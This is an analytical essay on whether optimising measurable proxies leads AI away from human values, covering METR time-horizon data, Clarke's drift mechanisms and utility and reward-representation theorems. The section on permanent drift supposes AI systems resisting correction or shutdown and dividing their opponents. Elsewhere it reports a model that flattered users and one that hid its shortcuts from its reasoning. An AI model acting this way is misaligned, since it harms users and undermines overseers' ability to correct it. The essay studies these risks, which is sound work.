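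METR's figures cover a longer period. They track a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original data, or an eightfold increase each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the figures for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, and models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

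The models are still weak on some of those tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Both readings of the evidence can be correct, because the gap can grow while AI improves at both kinds of task. Suppose AI can now do checkable tasks that take people eight hours and open-ended tasks that take them one hour. If both lengths double every four months, they will be 64 hours and eight hours after a year. The difference will have grown from seven hours to 56, although the ratio will still be eight to one. If the length of open-ended tasks doubles only once in that year, the ratio will rise to 32 to one. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to test several generations of models on both kinds of task and time people doing the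 same tasks.

The closest thing to this comparison is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. This is partly because METR timed generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the relevant field may work up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates are three to four times too long.

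The article also finds that the figure for OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. This supports the view that the gap is growing, at least between tidy tasks and messy ones. But staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would make progress look slower than it is. Someone could also check the results of many of these tasks, so the figures are better evidence about everyday engineering than about goals such as wisdom or a good life.

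*Infinite midwit* goes much further, claiming that AI is as weak on vague problems as it was in 2022 and shows no sign of improving. METR's results count against this, since they show improvement on tasks that are hard to score. The essay relies mainly on the quality of AI writing, where a reader could miss real progress or see progress that isn't there.

Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate applies to the kinds of tasks that people can easily measure. Progress on other tasks may have sped up too, or hardly at all.

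AI is clearly better at work that is easy to check, and the gap has probably grown, at least for software. The evidence about the cause is weaker. Companies have put a lot of money into programming and mathematics, which also have plenty of data, and original research is harder than fixing a bug. Some of the gap could be due to difficulty, money and data rather than ease of verification, the cause proposed in the verifier's law.

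### Three objections to the forecast

Critics of Christiano's argument point out that earlier methods also worked only on problems people could put into numbers, and society did not neglect everything else. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which finds the best solution to a large class of problems with numerical goals and limits. When he later used it to plan his own diet, the computer's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts, he chose a common-sense diet instead.

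Defenders of the forecast reply that a diet plan is only a recommendation, whereas people increasingly let learning systems act without approving each step. Later cases support both sides. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users resembled the vinegar recommendation, because people could see the problem and the company withdrew the update within days. By contrast, the patients who missed out when an algorithm used health costs in place of health needs could not see their scores or compare them with other people's. The diet example is reassuring when the people affected can recognise a bad result and refuse it.

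Critics also objected, at the end of the 2010s, that machine learning was already widespread and the predicted decline had not appeared. Defenders answered that biased algorithms and social media feeds were early signs of it. The evidence on feeds has since improved, but it shows more clearly which posts a ranking favours than whether the ranking has any lasting effect on readers. Researchers have documented harm from particular proxies and a gap in capability, but they have not shown that society is losing its ability to steer its own future. The forecast is hard to refute on this point because, if it is right, the usual indicators will look good while things go wrong.

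The remaining objection is that the need for measurable goals is only one of machine learning's weaknesses, so there is no reason to single it out. Machine learning also needs a lot of data and has struggled with cause and effect. For instance, a country's economic output is measurable, but 75 years of quarterly figures provide only 300 data points. Those who single out measurability expect AI to overcome most of its other weaknesses as it improves, but not the lack of a score for goals that nobody can measure.

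Some recent failures support the critics. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) describes a software engineer who told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Anyone can check that answer, so difficulty of measurement does not explain the mistake. But developers can collect such questions and train their models on the correct answers, which is what the defenders would expect. Economic output is a problem for the verifier's law only if "measurable" means that it can be written as a number. It fails Wei's conditions because each result takes months and nobody can test many policies on the same country at once. Christiano likewise wrote about goals that people can measure over short periods.

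People also disagree about what general AI systems will learn from checkable tasks. A program that could manipulate consumers and regulators for years would need a broad understanding of the world, so critics argue that it should also understand a vague request, such as "help Bob find out what is true". A defender can reply that a program may understand a request without pursuing it, and that a model trained to get high ratings may keep seeking them in longer tasks. METR's results suggest that some skill carries over to tasks that are hard to score. The GPT-4o episode shows that a very capable model can still learn to please users at their expense.

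### Could the drift become permanent?

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asks why people would not stop using these systems once they saw the damage, and describes three mechanisms that could delay a response. Organisations have short-term incentives, so a police chief with a crime target and a small budget may keep a biased prediction program because dropping it would make the department's figures look worse. People who profit from a system may lobby against regulating it. People may also be unsure whether anything is wrong, since it is easier to defend a system that has good figures than to criticise it based on a vague sense that life could be better.

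The other two mechanisms could make the damage permanent. If AI does most of the work of doctors and lawyers, people may close the schools that train human ones, and then they could not switch the systems off without great disruption. The systems might also resist correction, because being switched off would lower their scores. A limited program that minimises complaints about the police might better protect people who don't complain. A more general one might cut funding for research into alternatives or divide the people who oppose it.

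Clarke finds partial precedents in history. Farming may have made people less healthy, but farming communities outnumbered and displaced their neighbours, and their larger populations could not go back to hunting and gathering. In New Zealand, the Māori sold land to the British for guns and tools, and tribes with guns devastated those without them in wars. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Trade benefited both sides at first, but the British later broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

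Clarke chose cases in which people failed to change course, so they show that the mechanisms can work but not how often they do. Clarke suggests also looking for cases in which people did change course. One candidate is the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, under which governments phased out profitable products because of a long-term harm. New Zealand is also an imperfect comparison, because the British had their own plans from the beginning. An AI system would need something like plans of its own to resist correction in the same way.

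Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, liked Clarke's analysis and thought dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect permanent damage. But he doubted some of the details. He thought people might prefer a biased program with less crime and lower costs to biased officers with more crime and higher costs, even after careful thought. Clarke accepted this, but added that each such choice could make it harder to reject more powerful systems later.

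Shah also questioned whether AI would make institutions harder to understand, because researchers can examine the inside of a program more easily than a human brain, and AI systems that replace individual workers would probably communicate in ordinary language. Another reader objected that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, while finding out why Facebook's program showed someone a post is much harder. Chatbots can now give reasons for what they do, which supports Shah, but those reasons can be incomplete. In Google's accidental training run, a model learned to leave more of its shortcuts out of its reasoning.

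It is also unclear how bad a permanent drift would be. Clarke's possibilities range from human extinction to a world in which people live better than they do today but have less influence over the future. The harm varies among existing institutions too. Pressure to publish distorts academic research, yet universities still produce a lot of important work. CompStat, a system that American police forces use to track crime, may have done more harm than good, because it encouraged officers to leave crimes out of the records and to target people unjustly. According to a podcast that Clarke cites, reported crime in New York was down 80% in one year, while officers put the real fall at about 40%. If the earlier records were complete and the officers were right, the police recorded only about a third of crimes after the fall.

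## Can every value be written as a number?

Honest records would have improved CompStat's figures, because a true number of crimes exists whether or not the police record it. According to the representation claim, some values have no true number, so better measurement would not help. Economists and mathematicians settled much of the mathematical part of this dispute decades ago. They started from comparisons, such as a parent's judgement that one school is better than another, and asked when a set of numbers can match them all.

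### From a ranking to a number

Suppose a parent is comparing four schools. The parent's ranking is *complete* if, for any two schools, the parent either prefers one or finds them equally good. It is *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. Numbers have both properties, so they can't match a ranking that lacks either one. Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of options can be written as numbers, according to the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. One way is to score each school by counting the schools it is at least as good as, including itself. Without ties, the best of the four scores 4 and the worst scores 1.

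Some choices have infinitely many options, such as every combination of teaching hours and spending. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that such options can be given numbers that match their ranking if the ranking is complete, transitive and *continuous*. Continuity means that if A is better than B, it stays better after any small enough change to either.

These numbers record only the order. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 1,000 would match the parent's ranking as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the scores don't show how much better one school is than another. A program that has to take risks needs this information, because it must compare a small chance of something very good with a near certainty of something ordinary.

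In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can guide such choices. They considered rankings of gambles, and required two conditions besides completeness and transitivity:

- *Independence*: if the parent prefers A to B, the parent also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*, in a version for gambles: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

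A ranking of gambles meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function $u$ whose average value puts the gambles in the same order. The continuity condition gives a way to find $u$. The best school gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the parent finds school B exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best school and a 30% chance of the worst, then $u(B) = 0.7$. The ranking fixes these numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ.

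Such a number has no meaning beyond the comparisons it comes from. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) makes this point about rewards in machine learning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they express the same preferences.

The theorems also prove only that a function exists, not that anyone can write it down. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that nobody could do so for realistic decisions. Even a shopper with just 24 criteria could not score a product's elegance precisely, or say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. If each criterion had ten levels, there would be $10^{24}$ possible products, and a computer that scored a billion of them a second would need about 32 million years. If the criteria contributed separately, 240 scores would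 be enough, but Heylighen replies that in practice they interact. This is a strong argument against writing out a complete value function by hand, but it doesn't rule out that such a function exists or that a program could learn a useful approximation from examples.

### A priority that never gives way

Some rankings have no matching function at all. Suppose a hospital always chooses the safer treatment, however small the difference, and considers comfort only when two treatments are equally safe. The name for this is a *lexicographic* ranking, because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then the second. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* mention, Debreu showed that no ordinary utility function can represent it. Let safety and comfort each take any value from 0 to 1. The proof runs as follows:

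1. Suppose a matching function $u$ exists. At any safety level $x$, full comfort beats none, so $u(x, 0) < u(x, 1)$. The two values mark out an interval on the number line.
2. At any higher safety level, even a treatment with no comfort beats everything at level $x$. Its interval therefore lies entirely above the interval for $x$, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Pick one from each, and every safety level has a fraction of its own.
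4. But it is possible to number all the fractions first, second, third and so on, and impossible to do the same for all the levels between 0 and 1. There aren't enough fractions, so $u$ cannot exist.

The proof depends on infinitely fine differences. If the hospital scores safety and comfort in whole points from 0 to 100, then $101 \times \text{safety} + \text{comfort}$ gives the right order. Computers store only finitely many values, so this proof alone does not rule out programming the hospital's rule.

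The hospital's rule is harder to write as a number when treatments carry risk. Suppose the hospital applies the rule to average safety, and that treatment A has safety 1 and comfort 1, B has safety 1 and comfort 0, and C has 0 for both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes continuity, which requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. A for certain is better than B, but even a one-in-a-billion chance of C brings average safety below 1 and makes the gamble worse than B. No gamble is exactly as good as B, so the theorem does not apply, even with only three treatments. Few people who say "safety first" mean it this strictly, since most would accept a one-in-a-billion risk to avoid severe pain.

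### Two careers

Incomplete preferences are a more common difficulty. In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) discusses a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Suppose someone has looked into both and finds neither better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make accounting the better one. But the person still doesn't find accounting better with the higher salary. This reasoning, called the small-improvement argument, shows that the two careers were not equally good, even though neither was better.

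If the argument is right, the values of these careers can't be written as single numbers. The accounting job's number would have to be higher than, lower than or equal to the skydiving job's, and the person has rejected all three.

Chang argues that the careers can still be compared. She proposes a fourth relation, *parity*, for options that are comparable although none of the usual three relations holds. She defends this with a chaining argument about cases such as Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly a better artist than some terrible sculptor, and a series of slightly better sculptors could lead from that one up to Michelangelo. One small improvement in sculpture shouldn't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

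Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that the chaining argument is probably a version of an ancient puzzle about vagueness. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet taking them all does. If comparability is vague in the same way, many harmless steps could add up to a false conclusion. If it is precise, Elson argues, the chaining argument either assumes its conclusion or gives an opponent no reason to accept it. This reply weakens the case for parity more than it strengthens the case for a single number, because careers that nobody can compare have no common number either.

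A more direct reply is that one career may really be better, and the person may not know which. Chang rejects this explanation for the cases that interest her in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*. It is harder to believe about tastes, because someone who has just drunk tea and coffee and prefers neither doesn't seem to be missing any information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes three kinds of incompleteness that help to separate these replies. A gap in a person's preferences may have one right answer that more thought or knowledge would reveal, several acceptable answers, or none. If there is one right answer, a single number exists and research might find it. If there are several, which is one way to understand vagueness, many scales are equally acceptable. If there is none, any single scale misdescribes the person's view.

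A simpler explanation is that people just don't notice small differences. Most people can't taste one extra grain of sugar in coffee, yet they may prefer a cup with none to a cup with 999 grains. A single number can handle this if differences count only above some threshold $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.7$, scores of 0 for the accounting job, 1 for the better-paid version and 0.5 for skydiving fit all three of the person's judgements. But now let skydiving have a better-paid version too, and suppose the person prefers it to ordinary skydiving but cannot rank either version against either accounting job. Write $A$ and $A^+$ for the accounting jobs' scores, and $S$ and $S^+$ for the skydiving jobs'. Each rise in pay has to exceed the threshold, so

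$$(A^+ - A) + (S^+ - S) > 2\delta, \quad\text{which means}\quad (A^+ - S) + (S^+ - A) > 2\delta.$$

At least one difference in the second pair of brackets must then exceed $\delta$, so the person should be able to rank a better-paid job against the ordinary version of the other one. Since no threshold fits the pattern, it rules out inattention to small differences, but not ignorance or vagueness.

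A reward model has to give these careers scores anyway. Suppose raters split evenly between accounting and skydiving, still split evenly when accounting pays slightly more, and choose the higher salary 95% of the time when pay is the only difference. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores in the Bradley-Terry formula are about −0.66 for accounting, 0 for skydiving and 0.66 for better-paid accounting. The model predicts that 66% of raters will choose better-paid accounting over skydiving, though only half do, and that 79% will choose the higher salary, though 95% do. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct either figure.

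### Rewards that add up over time

Reinforcement learning requires more than a number for each outcome, because its programs receive rewards step by step and try to maximise the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In most systems the reward is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the program's current situation (its state) and the action it takes there.

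Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what this assumes. They ranked histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and gambles between them. A suitable Markov reward exists if and only if the ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*. It says that putting the same step $t$ in front of two possible futures, $A$ and $B$, multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on $t$:

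$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

The first step can therefore shrink or erase a preference between two futures, but cannot reverse it. If a ranking meets only the first four conditions, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history.

Completeness is one of the conditions, so the hypothesis does not cover the two careers. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws this conclusion and asks researchers to be aware of what they give up when they write a reward function.

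Some clear goals fail the fifth condition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions. In a school version, a program chooses reading or arithmetic for each morning and each afternoon. The school wants one session of each per day, in either order. The program's only input is whether it is morning or afternoon, and the reward can depend only on the time of day and the subject. The rewards for reading and arithmetic are $m_R$ and $m_A$ in the morning, and $n_R$ and $n_A$ in the afternoon.

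| Morning | Afternoon | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arithmetic | Yes | $m_R + n_A$ |
| Arithmetic | Reading | Yes | $m_A + n_R$ |
| Reading | Reading | No | $m_R + n_R$ |
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | No | $m_A + n_A$ |

If each acceptable timetable earned more than each unacceptable one, the first two totals would add up to more than the last two. But both pairs add up to $m_R + m_A + n_R + n_A$, so no choice of rewards works, even if afternoon rewards count for less. Changing the morning subject reverses which afternoon subject is better, and that violates the fifth condition.

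The school can solve this by letting the program remember the morning. An afternoon reward of 1 for a change of subject, and 0 otherwise, is then enough. The school could also insist on reading first, because Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for any one fixed rule of behaviour, some Markov reward makes that rule the best. They consider this too weak a test, since programs rarely find the best behaviour in a complicated environment. A useful reward also has to rank the imperfect behaviours that a program might learn.

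To check whether such failures are rare, Abel and colleagues generated small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable behaviours for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express, and these became more common as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. Random sets may not resemble people's goals. The researchers also found an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists, if the designer knows the environment exactly. A goal may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

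### Combining goals and people

A designer with several goals could give each one its own reward and then combine them. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the combined ranking only if the combination is a weighted sum. Suppose a school judges each teaching plan by the subject that improves less. One plan raises reading by 10 points and arithmetic by 0, another does the reverse, and a third raises both by 4, so the school prefers the third. A weighted sum with positive weights $w_R$ and $w_A$ gives the better of the first two plans at least $5(w_R + w_A)$ and the third only $4(w_R + w_A)$.

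This school's ranking can be written as a number, the smaller of the two gains, but a program can't build up that number by adding Markov rewards. Caution about risk is similar. Skalse and Abate compare a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Someone who values totals by their square roots prefers the certain 5, by about 2.24 to 1.66. These preferences meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but a Markov reward cannot in general represent preferences based on the square root of a total.

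Combining several people's rankings can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three residents rank a library, a park and a bus route. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks them park, bus, library, and the third ranks them bus, library, park. Two of the three prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to the bus, and two prefer the bus to the library. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no numbers assigned to the three options can represent them, although each resident's own ranking is complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related result for one person who ranks options by several considerations, such as cost and beauty.

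Using the strength of people's preferences avoids the circle. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if every resident and the group as a whole maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every resident is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the residents' utilities. His theorem, which Skalse and Abate's result resembles, doesn't supply the weights. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, regards whose interests count as a question of governance that engineers can't settle alone.

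In 2018, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single exact objective. He based this on philosophers' proofs that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy several conditions at once, though most people find each of them obvious. Instead, he suggested using partial rankings or uncertainty between several rankings. A complete ranking is still possible if one of the conditions is dropped, but each is hard to give up.

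### What richer mathematics can do, and what it costs

Mathematics has plenty of objects besides single numbers. A *partial order*, a ranking with gaps, can record that better-paid accounting beats ordinary accounting and leave skydiving unranked against both. A set of utility functions can record the same judgements with numbers:

| Career | Scale 1 (security) | Scale 2 (adventure) |
|---|---|---|
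| Accounting | 6 | 3 |
| Better-paid accounting | 7 | 4 |
| Skydiving | 3 | 9 |

One career counts as better than another only if it is better on both scales. Every transitive ranking, however many pairs it leaves unranked, can be represented in this way by some set of utility functions, though the set may have to be infinite.

Using two scales makes it difficult to choose between the careers. Averaging the scales favours skydiving over better-paid accounting, by 6 to 5.5, while judging each career by its worse score favours better-paid accounting, by 4 to 3. Multiplying the first scale by 10 reverses both results, even though the scale still expresses the same preferences. Averaging then favours better-paid accounting, by 37 to 19.5, and the worse score favours skydiving, by 9 to 4. Both rules need a common unit for security and adventure, which the separate scales were meant to avoid.

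Leaving some options unranked can also cause problems. If a program doesn't rank skydiving against accounting, and accepts any swap it doesn't rank as worse, it could trade better-paid accounting for skydiving, then skydiving for ordinary accounting. It would end up with a worse job than it started with. It can avoid this by recording what it has given up, which takes memory, or by asking a person to choose, which takes their time.

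A *vector reward* is a list of rewards, one for each goal. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies the same kind of two-state task as the timetable, and Bowling and colleagues note that such lists can express strictly more than a single Markov reward. For the timetable, the program can count reading and arithmetic sessions separately, and the school can require at least one of each per day. Without such requirements, a list often leaves too many options to choose from. If 1,000 options have random, independent scores for two goals, on average about 7 of them are not beaten on both goals by any other option. With three goals, about 29 are not beaten on all of them, and with five, about 157.

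Constraints narrow the choice, but someone has to set the limits, and their wording affects which choices are allowed. Bowling and colleagues use the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its owner wants the fastest service whose average safety margin is at least zero. Route A has a speed score of 2 and a margin of 0, while route B has a speed score of 4 and a margin of −1. Of these two, only A is allowed. Route C has a speed score of 1 and a margin of +1. If the taxi takes C on half its trips, it can take B on the other half and still meet the limit, with an average speed score of 2.5. Combining C with A gives only 1.5. The preference for A over B has reversed, which breaks the independence condition, and passengers are in danger on half the trips. A limit on every trip would protect them, but it would rule out all travel if no route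 were safe enough.

Rewards that depend on history can express the timetable and many other goals, but they require the program to remember what has happened. Thirty sessions with two possible subjects have more than a billion possible histories, too many for a program to learn each one separately. A summary of the history may be enough. If the school only wants equal numbers of reading and arithmetic sessions, the program needs to remember just two counts. But someone has to know which details matter, and any that the summary leaves out become unmentioned attributes.

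Saying that no single number fits a value is therefore a much narrower claim than saying that mathematics cannot represent it. Two columns of numbers describe the careers, two counts describe the timetable, and any list of comparisons is a mathematical object, even if it has gaps and contradictions. Neth's conditions for proxy failure don't need a unique utility function either. To defend the stronger claim, someone would have to argue that the comparisons leave out part of the value, such as a parent's reasons for preferring a school. That may be true, but theorems about rankings can't prove it, because they start from the comparisons.

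## Does the bias come from mathematics itself?

The theorems about rankings apply only after someone has turned what a parent knows about two schools into comparisons. Critics who blame mathematics for the bias mostly object to that conversion. They argue that turning knowledge into data always loses something that a program trained on the data cannot recover.

### What people leave out when they make data

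In *The Limits of Data*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes meeting machine learning researchers who were developing AI to make "good art". One of them told him they had defined this as the hours people spent watching Netflix. Nguyen objected that good art can also move people or teach them something, and that training on viewing hours might produce addictive art instead. The researchers replied that they would use a large dataset with a better measure if he showed them one. Nguyen thinks it very unlikely that anyone will ever have such a dataset.

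Nguyen's reason is that data has to mean the same thing to people who have never met. He gives each student essay a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. In the comments, he can judge the essay by what the student was trying to do and refer to conversations they had in class. He advises a future journalist on style and a nursing student on applying ethical theories. A distant admissions office can do little with thousands of such comments, but it can average the grades. To produce something strangers can average, the teacher has to leave out whatever depends on knowing the student.

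Nguyen takes an older example from the historian Theodore Porter's book *Trust in Numbers*. People once measured land in hides, and a hide was the amount of land an average family needed to live on. To measure land this way, an assessor had to know about the soil, the fish and deer, and what happened in a drought. Officials far away couldn't check such a judgement, so centralised governments tended to switch to acres. Suppose one family lives on 40 acres of good soil and another on 120 acres of poor soil. Each has one hide, but a tax on acres would charge the second family three times as much.

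Porter also explains why officials like numbers even when experts could make better judgements. A number looks impartial, so using one protects officials from accusations of favouritism. In Porter's words, "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." When the US Congress worried about nepotism in arts funding, it made the National Endowment for the Arts justify its choices with ticket sales. Anyone can check ticket sales, but only someone who knows jazz can judge whether a jazz record is original.

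Data also needs categories, and the people who choose them decide what later users can find out. The international system for classifying causes of death and disease has separate codes for falls from a chair, a bed, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in the natural world, it has one code for cliffs and another for everything else, including trees and haystacks. However much of this data researchers had, they couldn't use it to find out whether more farm workers die falling from trees than from haystacks.

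*Commensuration*, putting different things on one common scale, can change those things. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, gives the example of gifts, which the anthropologist Marcel Mauss studied. People who receive a gift often feel they should give something back, but they wait before doing so. If a neighbour received a cake worth £12 and immediately handed over £12, the gift would become a sale. Sociologists also treat commensuration as a form of power. A government that offers a community money for its ancestral land assumes that the land has a price, which the community may dispute.

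People can also adopt a measure as their own goal, which Nguyen calls *value capture*. Academics start to care more about citations than understanding, and journalists more about clicks than news. This resembles the surrogation that Manheim found in management research, but Nguyen emphasises that a large institution designed the measure to suit its own needs, and that people who adopt it may stop noticing what it omits. He cites a machine learning system for predicting student success. Administrators chose its measures of success, such as graduation and drop-out rates, while students might have included mental health or friendships.

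All of this strongly supports the claim that data collected on a large scale favours some kinds of knowledge, but it gives weaker support to the claim that mathematics itself does. Nguyen limits his argument to data "as collected by real-world institutions", which have to economise and work at scale.

### Fairness as a formula

Computer scientists who study discrimination have written many mathematical definitions of fairness. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, warn of a *formalism trap*, in which designers mistake such a definition for the full meaning of fairness.

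They discuss COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that it was equally accurate for each group. Both can be right. Let $p$ be the share of a group who would reoffend, $v$ the share of "high-risk" labels that are correct, and $t$ the share of reoffenders whom the program labels high-risk. The share of harmless people it wrongly labels high-risk is then

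$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times t.$$

Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of the people a program labels high-risk would reoffend, and the program labels 80% of those who would reoffend high-risk. If half of the first group would reoffend but only a fifth of the second, the program wrongly labels as high-risk 20% of the people in the first group who would not reoffend, and 5% in the second. When groups reoffend at different rates, no program can make all three percentages the same in both groups unless its high-risk labels are always right.

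Mathematicians can prove that these definitions conflict, but a court can't use that proof to choose between them. Selbst and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the setting. An employer wastes an interview when a résumé-screening program wrongly lets someone through, whereas a defendant whom a program wrongly labels dangerous may stay in jail.

They also doubt that any definition of fairness based on outcomes could be enough. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but may be free to fire the same person for another reason, with the same outcome. A formula could include the employer's reason as a variable, so the example does not show that fairness cannot be defined mathematically. But someone would have to investigate to find the reason, and the people involved might never agree on it.

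People also contest and redefine fairness through elections, court cases and campaigns. Writing one definition into a program means taking a side, often without any public process. Legislators fix definitions too when they write laws, but the public knows who they are and can vote them out. Selbst and colleagues recommend asking whose problem each definition solves, rather than rejecting mathematics. They warn that designers may call a system fair simply because it contains a fairness formula.

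Their paper also describes how a number might change the judgement of someone who doesn't have to follow it. Courts have at least seven reasons to punish people, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score concerns only one of them, locking up dangerous people to keep them from reoffending. A judge who sees a precise figure for danger but none for rehabilitation may give danger more weight. Selbst and colleagues call for more attention to this possible effect but don't report that it has happened.

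### A world that fits the model

Brian Christian ends *The Alignment Problem* with a broader warning, which Recto (2021) quotes at length in *The Alignment Problem by Brian Christian*. Christian writes that even if researchers prevent the obvious disasters, people will still have to resist the movement towards a world that "increasingly is a formalism". He worries less that the models are false than that the world might come to match them.

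In an interview, Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, he explained what he meant with the example of a self-driving car whose designers forgot that people cross the road away from crossings. The car kills some of the people who do this, and most of the others stop. If 10% of pedestrians used to cross elsewhere and now only 1% do, the model's error has fallen from 10% to 1% without anyone improving the model. An engineer who looked only at its accuracy would think it was getting better.

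Christian does not think AI is the only cause. He attributes climate change to societies pursuing profit and economic output, an objective that left out sea levels. Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that people have long known that pursuing profit conflicts with protecting the climate. He thinks competition between people explains the delay in acting, not ignorance or a lack of technical ability. If Wiblin is right, adding sea levels to the model would not solve much, because some people would still gain from ignoring them.

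Schmer-Galunder goes further than most critics and objects to optimising values even after someone has defined them precisely. *Culture in the Code* says that machine learning optimises because its mathematics requires it. The field inherited optimisation from control theory, the branch of engineering behind missile guidance, where "better" has a clear meaning, such as a shorter route. Which of two societies is flourishing more is a moral and political question, and people who treat it as a search problem have assumed an answer to it.

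Schmer-Galunder compares AI to the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Germany, which the political scientist James Scott described in *Seeing Like a State*. Foresters cleared the undergrowth and planted timber trees at exact intervals, which made the wood easier to measure and raised production. Over several generations, the soil became poorer, the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease, and the forests began to die.

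This is a good example of neglect, but it doesn't fit the simple model in which the optimiser gains from whatever it gives up, because the undergrowth helped to produce the timber. A forester who maximised timber over 200 years would have had reason to keep the undergrowth, so part of the mistake was to measure success over too short a period. The forest was also ruined by people with measuring chains, without any learning system.

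### Mathematics without counting

Much of mathematics concerns order and structure rather than counting. A map of an underground railway, for example, shows which stations connect without showing how far apart they are. Mathematicians can prove that a knot will never come undone, however long or thick the rope. A ranking with gaps or a rule about sequences can describe preferences that no single number can, as the examples of the careers and the school timetable showed.

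Some objections to optimisation also assume less flexible mathematics than people actually have. Schmer-Galunder argues that optimisers treat more as always better, whereas courage is the right amount of risk for the situation. But an objective can reward the right amount. If $r$ is the risk someone takes and $d$ is the risk that the situation justifies, the score

$$-(r-d)^2$$

is highest when $r = d$, and it penalises cowardice as well as recklessness. Writing this formula takes a minute. Working out $d$ for a firefighter outside a burning house takes experience, and two experienced firefighters may disagree. The difficulty is real, but it lies in knowing what courage requires.

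*Culture in the Code* also relies on the physicist Norman Campbell's view that true measurement requires things that add up, as the lengths of two planks do when they are laid end to end. Beauty and love don't add up like this. Neither does temperature, since mixing two buckets of water at 20°C doesn't make water at 40°C, yet thermometers are very useful. The utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from choices between gambles are like temperatures in this respect. So failing Campbell's test doesn't prove that a value has no useful scale.

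Schmer-Galunder's best argument is about values that people destroy by aiming at them. Someone who keeps up a friendship because it is useful no longer has quite the same friendship. Adjusting the formula used to measure friendship doesn't fix this, because the problem is having friendship as a target. But a person can ruin a friendship in this way without mathematics, by cultivating it for business contacts. The argument is therefore a good reason not to make friendship an optimisation target, but it doesn't settle whether mathematics can describe friendship.

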